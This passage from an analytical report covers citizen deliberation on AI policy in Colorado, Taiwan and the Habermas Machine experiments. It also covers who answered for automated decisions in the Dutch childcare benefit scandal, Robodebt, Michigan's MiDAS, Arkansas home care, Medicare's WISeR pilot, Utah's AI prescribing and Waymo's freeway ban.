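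*A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes the lab's October 2025 deliberative poll on the proposals in Colorado's AI Act. The poll had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, as well as control groups. Even a perfectly random sample of 52 people has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the Colorado results could reveal only very large majorities or changes of opinion. Colorado replaced the Act in May 2026.

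### Taiwan's assembly and the law on online fraud

Taiwan's assembly had closer ties to government. On 23 March 2024 the Ministry of Digital Affairs, working with Stanford and a Taiwanese university, brought 447 people together online for an afternoon. They discussed how large platforms should use AI against deepfakes and false information, and whether the platforms or the government should take the lead. The ministry's report, *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, compares participants' views before and after the discussion.

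| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend AI systems that break information standards until someone has reviewed and corrected them | 90% | 84% |
| Fine platforms heavily if their use of AI damages information integrity | 90% | 86% |
| Have an independent civic group oversee fact-checking | 84% | 79% |
| Make platforms disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 83% | 56% |

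These results help show whether support for strict rules survives a discussion of their drawbacks, which the opinion polls left open. In Taiwan, most of it did. Support for suspending AI systems fell by only seven points, though support for disclosing algorithms fell by 27. Participants also became more likely to see both good and bad effects of AI on their daily lives, so they don't seem to have just turned for or against the technology. However, the evidence comes from one afternoon of discussion in one country, and the ministry reports no control group.

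According to Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, a language model combined the ideas of the assembly's groups into one package, more than 85% of participants were happy with it, and it became law. Tang says deepfake investment scams then fell by more than 94%. The legislature did act quickly, passing the anti-fraud act on 12 July after the Cabinet approved the bill in May, according to Focus Taiwan's *Anti-fraud act clears legislative floor* (2024).

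But the government had begun work on some of these measures before the assembly met. On 8 March, two weeks before the assembly, Taipei Times (2024) quoted Tang urging legislators to pass changes to the electronic signature law that would make impersonation harder. That is one of the two laws Tang attributes to the assembly. The ministry's report lists no discussion topic on fraud, and says only that the results match the draft anti-fraud act, which makes advertising platforms keep out fraudulent adverts and label deepfakes of people.

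The assembly seems more likely to have added support for the government's plans than to have come up with them. That support could still have mattered, since it gave legislators evidence that people of different political views would accept the rules. The 94% fall is harder to interpret because it comes from official figures, and scammers may have switched to methods those figures don't count.

### The Habermas Machine

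Someone usually has to write down what a group has agreed, and that person can influence the result. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI could do this job. The system, built mainly at Google DeepMind, is called the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

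Most groups had about five members, all living in the United Kingdom. Each person privately wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafted many group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predicted rankings in a simulated election to choose which drafts to show. Members then ranked these drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used the criticisms to produce revised statements, and the members voted again.

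To compare the system with people, the researchers set up 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. The mediators received training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. The groups preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. The AI's statements were longer, but length alone didn't explain why people endorsed them more. The mediators were amateurs, so the experiment doesn't show that AI would outperform a professional mediator.

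The researchers also measured agreement by subtracting the share of a group on one side of an issue from the share on the other. Agreement rose by about eight percentage points on average. In a group of five, one person changing sides shifts the measure by 40 points, so the average rise was equivalent to one person switching in every five groups. This change was modest, but people who only read and rated one another's opinions showed no change. Opinions seemed to converge in a similar way in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the effect may come from mediation rather than from AI.

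The machine's statements reflected minority views. The minority made up 29% of group members on average and had about that much weight in the first statements. Its weight rose to 36% after the criticisms. Members' own opinions still moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

Tessler and colleagues then ran a virtual assembly of 200 people representative of the UK population. Over three one-hour sessions, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit didn't change. None of the nine questions was about AI. Participants heard no experts, and the machine doesn't check facts, so if a group was misinformed, its statement might be well written but repeat the group's mistake.

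An AI mediator can also introduce its own biases. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* warns that the model may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English, which would give them less influence over which drafts the group sees. Whoever runs the system also chooses how to count the predicted votes, and could give dissenters more or less weight. Publishing the counting method would help. So would letting participants add their own drafts, because they could then vote down the AI's.

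Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, describe an "AI penalty", in which people are less willing to take part in a deliberation when AI helps to run it. If the people who stay away also tend to be more suspicious of AI in general, a panel that uses AI to discuss AI policy could be more favourable to the technology than the public is.

### Who takes part, and who sets the question

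How well these exercises represent a country depends more on who accepts the invitation than on how many people take part. Critics often say the groups are too small, which is a real problem with 52 people but much less of one with 1,000. Taiwan's ministry sent 200,000 random text messages and got 1,760 valid responses, less than 1%. The participants matched the population fairly well by age and region. But 88% had at least a college degree, and 93% used a computer or the internet at work, although the organisers had aimed for about 54%.

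Organisers can reduce this bias by paying people, lending them equipment and reserving places by education as well as age. They can't eliminate it, because people who enjoy discussing policy will always be more likely to accept an invitation. Legislators aren't typical citizens either, but voters can remove them. A panel breaks up after an afternoon and answers to nobody, which seems a good reason not to let it make law by itself.

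The sponsor's choice of question is a more serious problem. If the organisers ask only how a system should behave, participants won't reach a verdict on whether to build it, however good their discussion is. Polis helps by letting participants add their own statements, though the researchers still decided which of them were relevant. Taiwan's ministry had seven outside experts review its briefing material. A stronger protection would be to let participants set part of the agenda and to publish what they raise, even if the sponsor considers it off topic.

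The results are non-binding partly by design. A binding result would give a few hundred unelected people power over everyone else, and they might have missed something important, as OpenAI's participants may have done with political targeting. One compromise is to require the sponsor to answer each recommendation publicly by a fixed date and explain any it rejects. OpenAI has explained some of its refusals, but it did so voluntarily, and no outside body can reject a poor explanation.

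### Panels with a regulator, buyer or shareholder behind them

A citizens' panel would have more influence if it advised a public body that already had power over AI companies. The kind of influence would depend on whether the government was acting as regulator, customer or partner.

| Who runs the panel? | What could it influence? | What happens if the sponsor ignores it? | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
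| An AI company | How a model behaves | Usually nothing beyond bad publicity | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta |
| A regulator or ministry | Rules for every company it covers | Legislators can ask why; a court could too, if the law required a response | Taiwan's assembly |
| A public buyer | Contract terms for one system | Legislators or auditors can ask why | None of the exercises above |
| A public shareholder | How the government votes its shares | It depends on the law that set up the fund | None of the exercises above |

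A company can act fastest, because it can retrain a model without asking anyone. A regulator is slower but can bind companies that never wanted to consult the public. New York's new AI office, for example, could ask a panel how much risk to allow in a model's release before it writes its rules. But consultation backed by public authority can take a long time. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes how American patients, doctors and advocates helped redesign the formula that allocates donated kidneys. People widely praised the result, but according to the essay the redesign took 20 years.

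A panel attached to a shareholder would probably have the least direct effect on AI, because shareholders rarely vote on how a model behaves or when to release it. The commissioners in Senator Sanders's plan could ask a panel how to weigh jobs against safety, but they couldn't act on its answer alone.

Government purchasing looks like a better place to start. Suppose an agency must choose between two systems for assessing disability claims. One wrongly rejects 2% of valid claims and wrongly approves 6% of invalid ones, and the other does the reverse. A panel of claimants and other taxpayers could spend a weekend deciding which kind of error is worse, and the agency could write their answer into the contract as a test the seller has to pass. The test would cover only one system, but the agency could probably try this without a new law.

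## Who answers for automated decisions in welfare, health care and transport

Someone who wrongly loses a benefit because of an automated system needs to find out what happened, get the decision reversed and recover the money. Whether they can do this depends on who made the decision, who can inspect the system, who can stop it and who has to pay.

The best-documented cases are mostly ones that failed or attracted controversy. They show how automated systems go wrong and who answered for it, but not how often this happens, because nobody has studied a representative sample of the systems that governments use.

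### Benefit systems that governments ran themselves

The Dutch tax authority pays many parents an allowance towards childcare. From 2012, according to NL Times (2020), it treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a form incorrectly or paid too little of their own share of the costs. It stopped their allowance without giving reasons and demanded back what it had already paid. If a family received €10,000 and had to contribute €1,000, but could prove only €900 of that contribution, the authority could reclaim the full €10,000.

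From 2013 the authority used a model trained on past cases to score applications and help choose whom to investigate. The model treated not being a Dutch citizen as a sign of risk. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, but they couldn't see why an application had scored highly, so they had little basis for disagreeing with the score.

Between 2004 and 2019 the authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families. A lawyer for some of the parents, two news organisations and a few members of parliament uncovered the scandal over several years. Some parents who asked for their files received pages that were almost completely blacked out. Courts were little help because the country's highest administrative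 court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until 2019.

A parliamentary committee found that ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges had all played a part in the wrong done to parents accused of childcare fraud (DutchNews, *'Unparalleled wrong' was done to parents accused of childcare fraud*, 2020). The government resigned in January 2021, but prosecutors brought no charges, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte also led the next government. The state promised each family at least €30,000 (DutchNews, 2021). Three years later, many parents were still waiting for effective compensation, and one couple was still trying to get their children back (DutchNews, *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress*, 2024).

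Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, miscalculated welfare debts by averaging people's income. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office had only yearly totals, so the welfare agency divided the total by 26 and assumed that the person had earned the same amount every fortnight. Suppose someone had no income for 13 fortnights, reported this correctly and received benefits, then earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. The average is A$1,000 a fortnight, so this person appeared to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. The agency then left the person to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier.

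Australia's robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

People who appealed their debts could win. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases. But the tribunal didn't publish these decisions, and the agency avoided appealing to a level where a public ruling might have ended the practice, so each win cancelled one person's debt and left the method in place. Robodebt continued to rely solely on averaging until November 2019, when a test case reached the Federal Court. The social services department's own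 lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging was probably unlawful.

The Australian government settled with Robodebt victims in 2020 for A$1.2 billion, but most of that was refunds and cancelled debts. About A$112 million was compensation, or less than A$300 per person on average. A royal commission, an official inquiry that can compel witnesses and documents, reported in 2023. JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) reports that the commission recommended civil or criminal action against several people in a sealed chapter, so the public could not see their names. SBS reported that the commissioner advised against a further compensation scheme because she thought it would be too complex, and preferred higher welfare payments. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

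Neither case involved advanced AI. Robodebt's calculation could be done in a spreadsheet, and much of the harm in the Netherlands came from a harsh rule that people enforced. A modern AI model could probably read payslips and avoid Robodebt's error. But it wouldn't by itself give people reasons for a decision or a useful way to appeal, and its mistakes could be much harder to explain than Robodebt's division by 26. Using one would also make pursuing more people cheaper.

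### Systems that Michigan and Arkansas bought

Michigan's unemployment agency was under financial pressure when it bought its fraud-detection system. It had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). The $52 million system, MiDAS, started running in October 2013. It compared what claimants and employers had reported, and sent a questionnaire when the figures didn't match. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they found work. If nobody replied in time, MiDAS recorded fraud automatically. It also spread quarterly earnings evenly across the weeks of the quarter, much as Robodebt did with yearly earnings. The agency then demanded repayment plus penalties of up to four times the amount, and took money from wages and tax refunds.

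The Ford School gives an error rate of 93%. Another common figure, from Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), is that only 8% of appeals ended in a finding of fraud, but people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The agency's own 2017 review, which covered more cases, found errors in 85% of about 40,000 fraud findings that MiDAS had made alone, and in 44% of about 22,600 in which an employee was involved. The employees may have handled different kinds of cases, but their involvement didn't make the findings reliable.

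The state auditor found that the agency had failed to notify people properly in 2014, so they couldn't appeal in time. Some went bankrupt or fell behind on their bills, according to Bridge Michigan. Claimants sued the state in 2015, and the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they could receive damages. The state then agreed to pay $20 million, though not everyone the state had wrongly accused was eligible (Michigan Public, 2022). A judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the lawsuit began.

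FAST Enterprises built MiDAS, and SAS Institute supplied fraud-detection software. Claimants sued the companies too, but the state paid the $20 million settlement. Bridge Michigan reports that the state also awarded the consulting firm Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS.

In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of home care disabled people needed. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm that sorted people into levels of care based on their answers to a long questionnaire. Some lost more than 20 hours of help a week. According to an order by Judge D.P. Marshall, the first people to challenge the cuts in federal court included Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease.

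Lawsuits revealed two errors that the notices hadn't mentioned. A software company had installed a version of the algorithm that left out problems caused by diabetes, and a coding error gave hundreds of people with cerebral palsy the wrong hours, usually too few. Marshall ruled in 2016 that the state had to explain its cuts properly. In 2018 a state judge struck down the rule behind the algorithm because officials hadn't consulted the public as the law required. Arkansas later replaced the system, and in 2022 a federal appeals court allowed some patients to seek damages from officials personally.

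Secrecy can make such errors harder to find. Idaho's Medicaid agency called its own formula for home care budgets a trade secret until a court ordered its disclosure, so secrecy can arise even when the state doesn't buy from a company. When a company supplies the software, the state can require access and testing in the contract, which might have exposed Arkansas's coding errors before anyone lost care.

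### Medicare pays reviewers from the spending they avoid

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and some disabled people, began a pilot called WISeR in six states in January 2026. Private companies use AI to help judge whether certain treatments, such as steroid injections for back pain, meet Medicare's rules. A doctor can ask for approval in advance, or treat the patient first and wait for a company to review the claim before Medicare pays.

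WISeR's companies earn a share of the spending they prevent. Medicare's usual contractors are paid for the cost of their reviews, so they gain nothing from refusals. Hart and colleagues' model of cost cutting suggests that WISeR's companies will refuse too often unless Medicare can detect and punish wrongful refusals.

The *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, lists several safeguards. A human clinician must review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like at the company's expense, and the company loses its payment if the patient or doctor wins an appeal. CMS also audits companies' decisions, cuts their payments for poor quality and can expel them.

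The payment cuts look weak. EFF, a digital rights group that sued for records of the pilot, found that low quality scores reduce a company's pay by only 5–10%. If wrongful refusals that nobody overturned raised a company's pay by 20%, it would still earn 8% more after a 10% penalty than it would have without them. That penalty alone would make such refusals unprofitable only if they raised pay by less than about 11%. Expulsion is a bigger threat, but CMS would have to find another company to do the work.

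The right of appeal also has a gap. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that a doctor can appeal only after performing the treatment and submitting a claim. A patient whose doctor won't take that financial risk can ask for another review but has no denied claim to appeal. If the doctor goes ahead after a refusal, the patient must first receive a notice that Medicare may not pay, and may then have to cover the bill.

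The first months went badly. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS sent warning letters to four of the six companies. New Jersey's reviewer had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, although it was supposed to decide within three. Arizona's reviewer had sent no decision letters to patients or doctors. The companies that replied mostly blamed a rushed start. EFF's records show that Ohio's reviewer planned to approve every request automatically until its software was ready, and that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in three months.

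In Texas, the reviewer approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after a physician had looked at the refusals, according to the Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Physicians reversed more than half of the initial refusals, which shows that human review can matter, but also that the first stage refused many requests that met the rules. Private Medicare plans often approve more than 90% of requests, but a lower rate isn't surprising for WISeR because it targets treatments that officials already suspect of being wasteful.

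The best evidence on patients' treatment comes from a comparison of the six states with the rest of the country. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports that in the first six months, patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer steroid injections than trends elsewhere would predict, and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted treatments. The gap was largest in the first three months, when the companies had their worst backlogs, so delays may explain part of it. The researchers couldn't tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary, because that would require following the patients who went without it.

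In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, respondents reported that procedures they used to complete in about two weeks now took four to eight weeks just to get approval. The hospitals have their own reasons to dislike the pilot.

Congress had little say before WISeR started. GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the pilot in effect transfers decisions on some claims to the companies, and that the health department should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. The department said the pilot was only guidance. In July the Senate voted 50–46 against taking up a repeal. A Republican-led House committee had approved a ban on funding the pilot, but the bill stalled. The temporary law that funds the government expires on 11 December, which gives legislators another chance to stop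 the pilot.

### Utah's staged trust in AI prescribing

Utah lets companies try AI under agreements that temporarily relax specific rules. In January 2026 it allowed the company Doctronic to use AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. In October it approved what the company Nolla Health calls the first US pilot in which AI issues new prescriptions, for a short list of acne treatments. As described by Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, physician review of Nolla's prescriptions has three stages:

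1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews decisions after the AI has made them.
3. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

This is a sensible way to gather evidence on common mistakes, but it can't rule out rare ones. If physicians found no serious error in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. If they found none in the first 500, it could still be as high as 0.6%. That may be acceptable for acne creams, which rarely do serious harm, but much less so for blood thinners. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objects that such designs turn continuous human review into occasional checks.

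Doctronic's early results show why the checks matter. Over five months its AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians disagreed with 9% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Not every disagreement means a patient would have been harmed, but the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, who may have judged the AI generously. Utah has started an independent review.

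Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter in April asking the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The state refused, pointing out that physicians were still reviewing every renewal. According to KPCW's *Medical licensing board calls for suspension of Utah pilot program* (2026), the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, though outside testers found ways someone might misuse the system.

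Utah's AI office can change or cancel the pilot if it misses safety targets. However, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists both protecting the public and fostering innovation among the office's goals. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict. The agency that regulates the industry must also approve any agreement, but the doctors on the licensing board had no veto over this pilot.

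A patient harmed by an AI's bad prescription has a clearer route to payment than most people in the welfare cases. When its pilot began, Doctronic said it had malpractice insurance for the AI's decisions. Utah's agreements can also require a company to compensate users, but no reported case has tested the insurance or such a requirement.

### California and Waymo

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no crashes or injuries, and paused driverless freeway rides across the country. Its cars kept running on city streets, where they were giving more than half a million rides a week, according to *Fortune*.

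*Fortune* also reported Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Outsiders can check part of this because federal rules require companies to report driverless crashes and the government publishes the reports. It is harder to choose a comparison group of human drivers who face the same roads and conditions.

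A car can be safer than human drivers on average and still handle a closed freeway badly, so Waymo's figures don't show that California was wrong. Waymo had offered the public freeway rides for only about a year, so most of the 270 million miles were probably on ordinary streets. But the ban could lead to more deaths if Waymo's cars are safer on freeways too and passengers switch to human drivers. California limited that risk by restricting only freeway driving instead of withdrawing Waymo's permission to operate.

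Waymo develops the software and runs the driverless cars, so an injured person knows whom to sue. Police have found it harder to enforce traffic laws because there is no driver to ticket. Since July 2026, California officers have been able to send the company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law.

### Notice, records and the power to stop

| | Who decided? | Who could inspect? | Who could stop it? | Who paid? |
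|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | Tax officials, helped by a risk model | Parliament, after years of pressure | Ministers, parliament and the courts | The state, often years late |
| Robodebt | The welfare agency, by averaging income | Tribunals, one case at a time; later a royal commission | Ministers or the Federal Court | The state |
| MiDAS | Software, often without a human check | The state auditor and the courts | The agency or the courts | The state: $20 million, but not to everyone |
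| Arkansas home care | An algorithm, using patients' answers | Patients' lawyers, through the courts | The state or the courts | Patients, in lost care; some could seek damages |
| WISeR | Private companies; a clinician reviews refusals | CMS; the public, after a lawsuit | CMS or Congress | Patients, in delays and some bills; companies lose fees on successful appeals |
| Utah prescribing | AI, with less physician review over time | State officials and the companies' physicians | State officials | Probably the company or its insurer |
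| Waymo on freeways | Waymo's software | Regulators; the public, through crash reports | California or Waymo | Waymo, in lost business |

In all four welfare cases, people struggled to learn why they had lost money or care. An appeal is little use to someone who doesn't know what to dispute, or who hears about the decision after the deadline. Even a good appeals system may fix only individual cases, as it did with Robodebt. Agencies could reduce this problem by publishing the share of automated decisions they reverse and suspending any system that exceeds a set limit. MiDAS would have exceeded almost any limit within months.

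Outsiders usually got records only when someone could compel their release. The Dutch parliament and Australia's royal commission took sworn evidence, and patients in Arkansas relied on a court. EFF obtained about 1,000 pages on WISeR within months of suing, early enough for Congress to act on them, but the pages left important questions about the companies' AI unanswered. The Pentagon's investigation of its own strike on the school in Minab is less open to outsiders.

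For each of these systems, someone had the legal power to stop it. The officials closest to the welfare systems had reasons not to use that power, because the systems promised savings and stopping them meant admitting a mistake. CMS has a similar reason to keep WISeR going. California had no financial stake in Waymo's freeway trips, and it acted before anyone was hurt. This comparison suggests giving the power to stop a system to someone other than the agency that saves money by running it. However, a car in a closed construction zone is also much easier to notice than a wrong debt notice.
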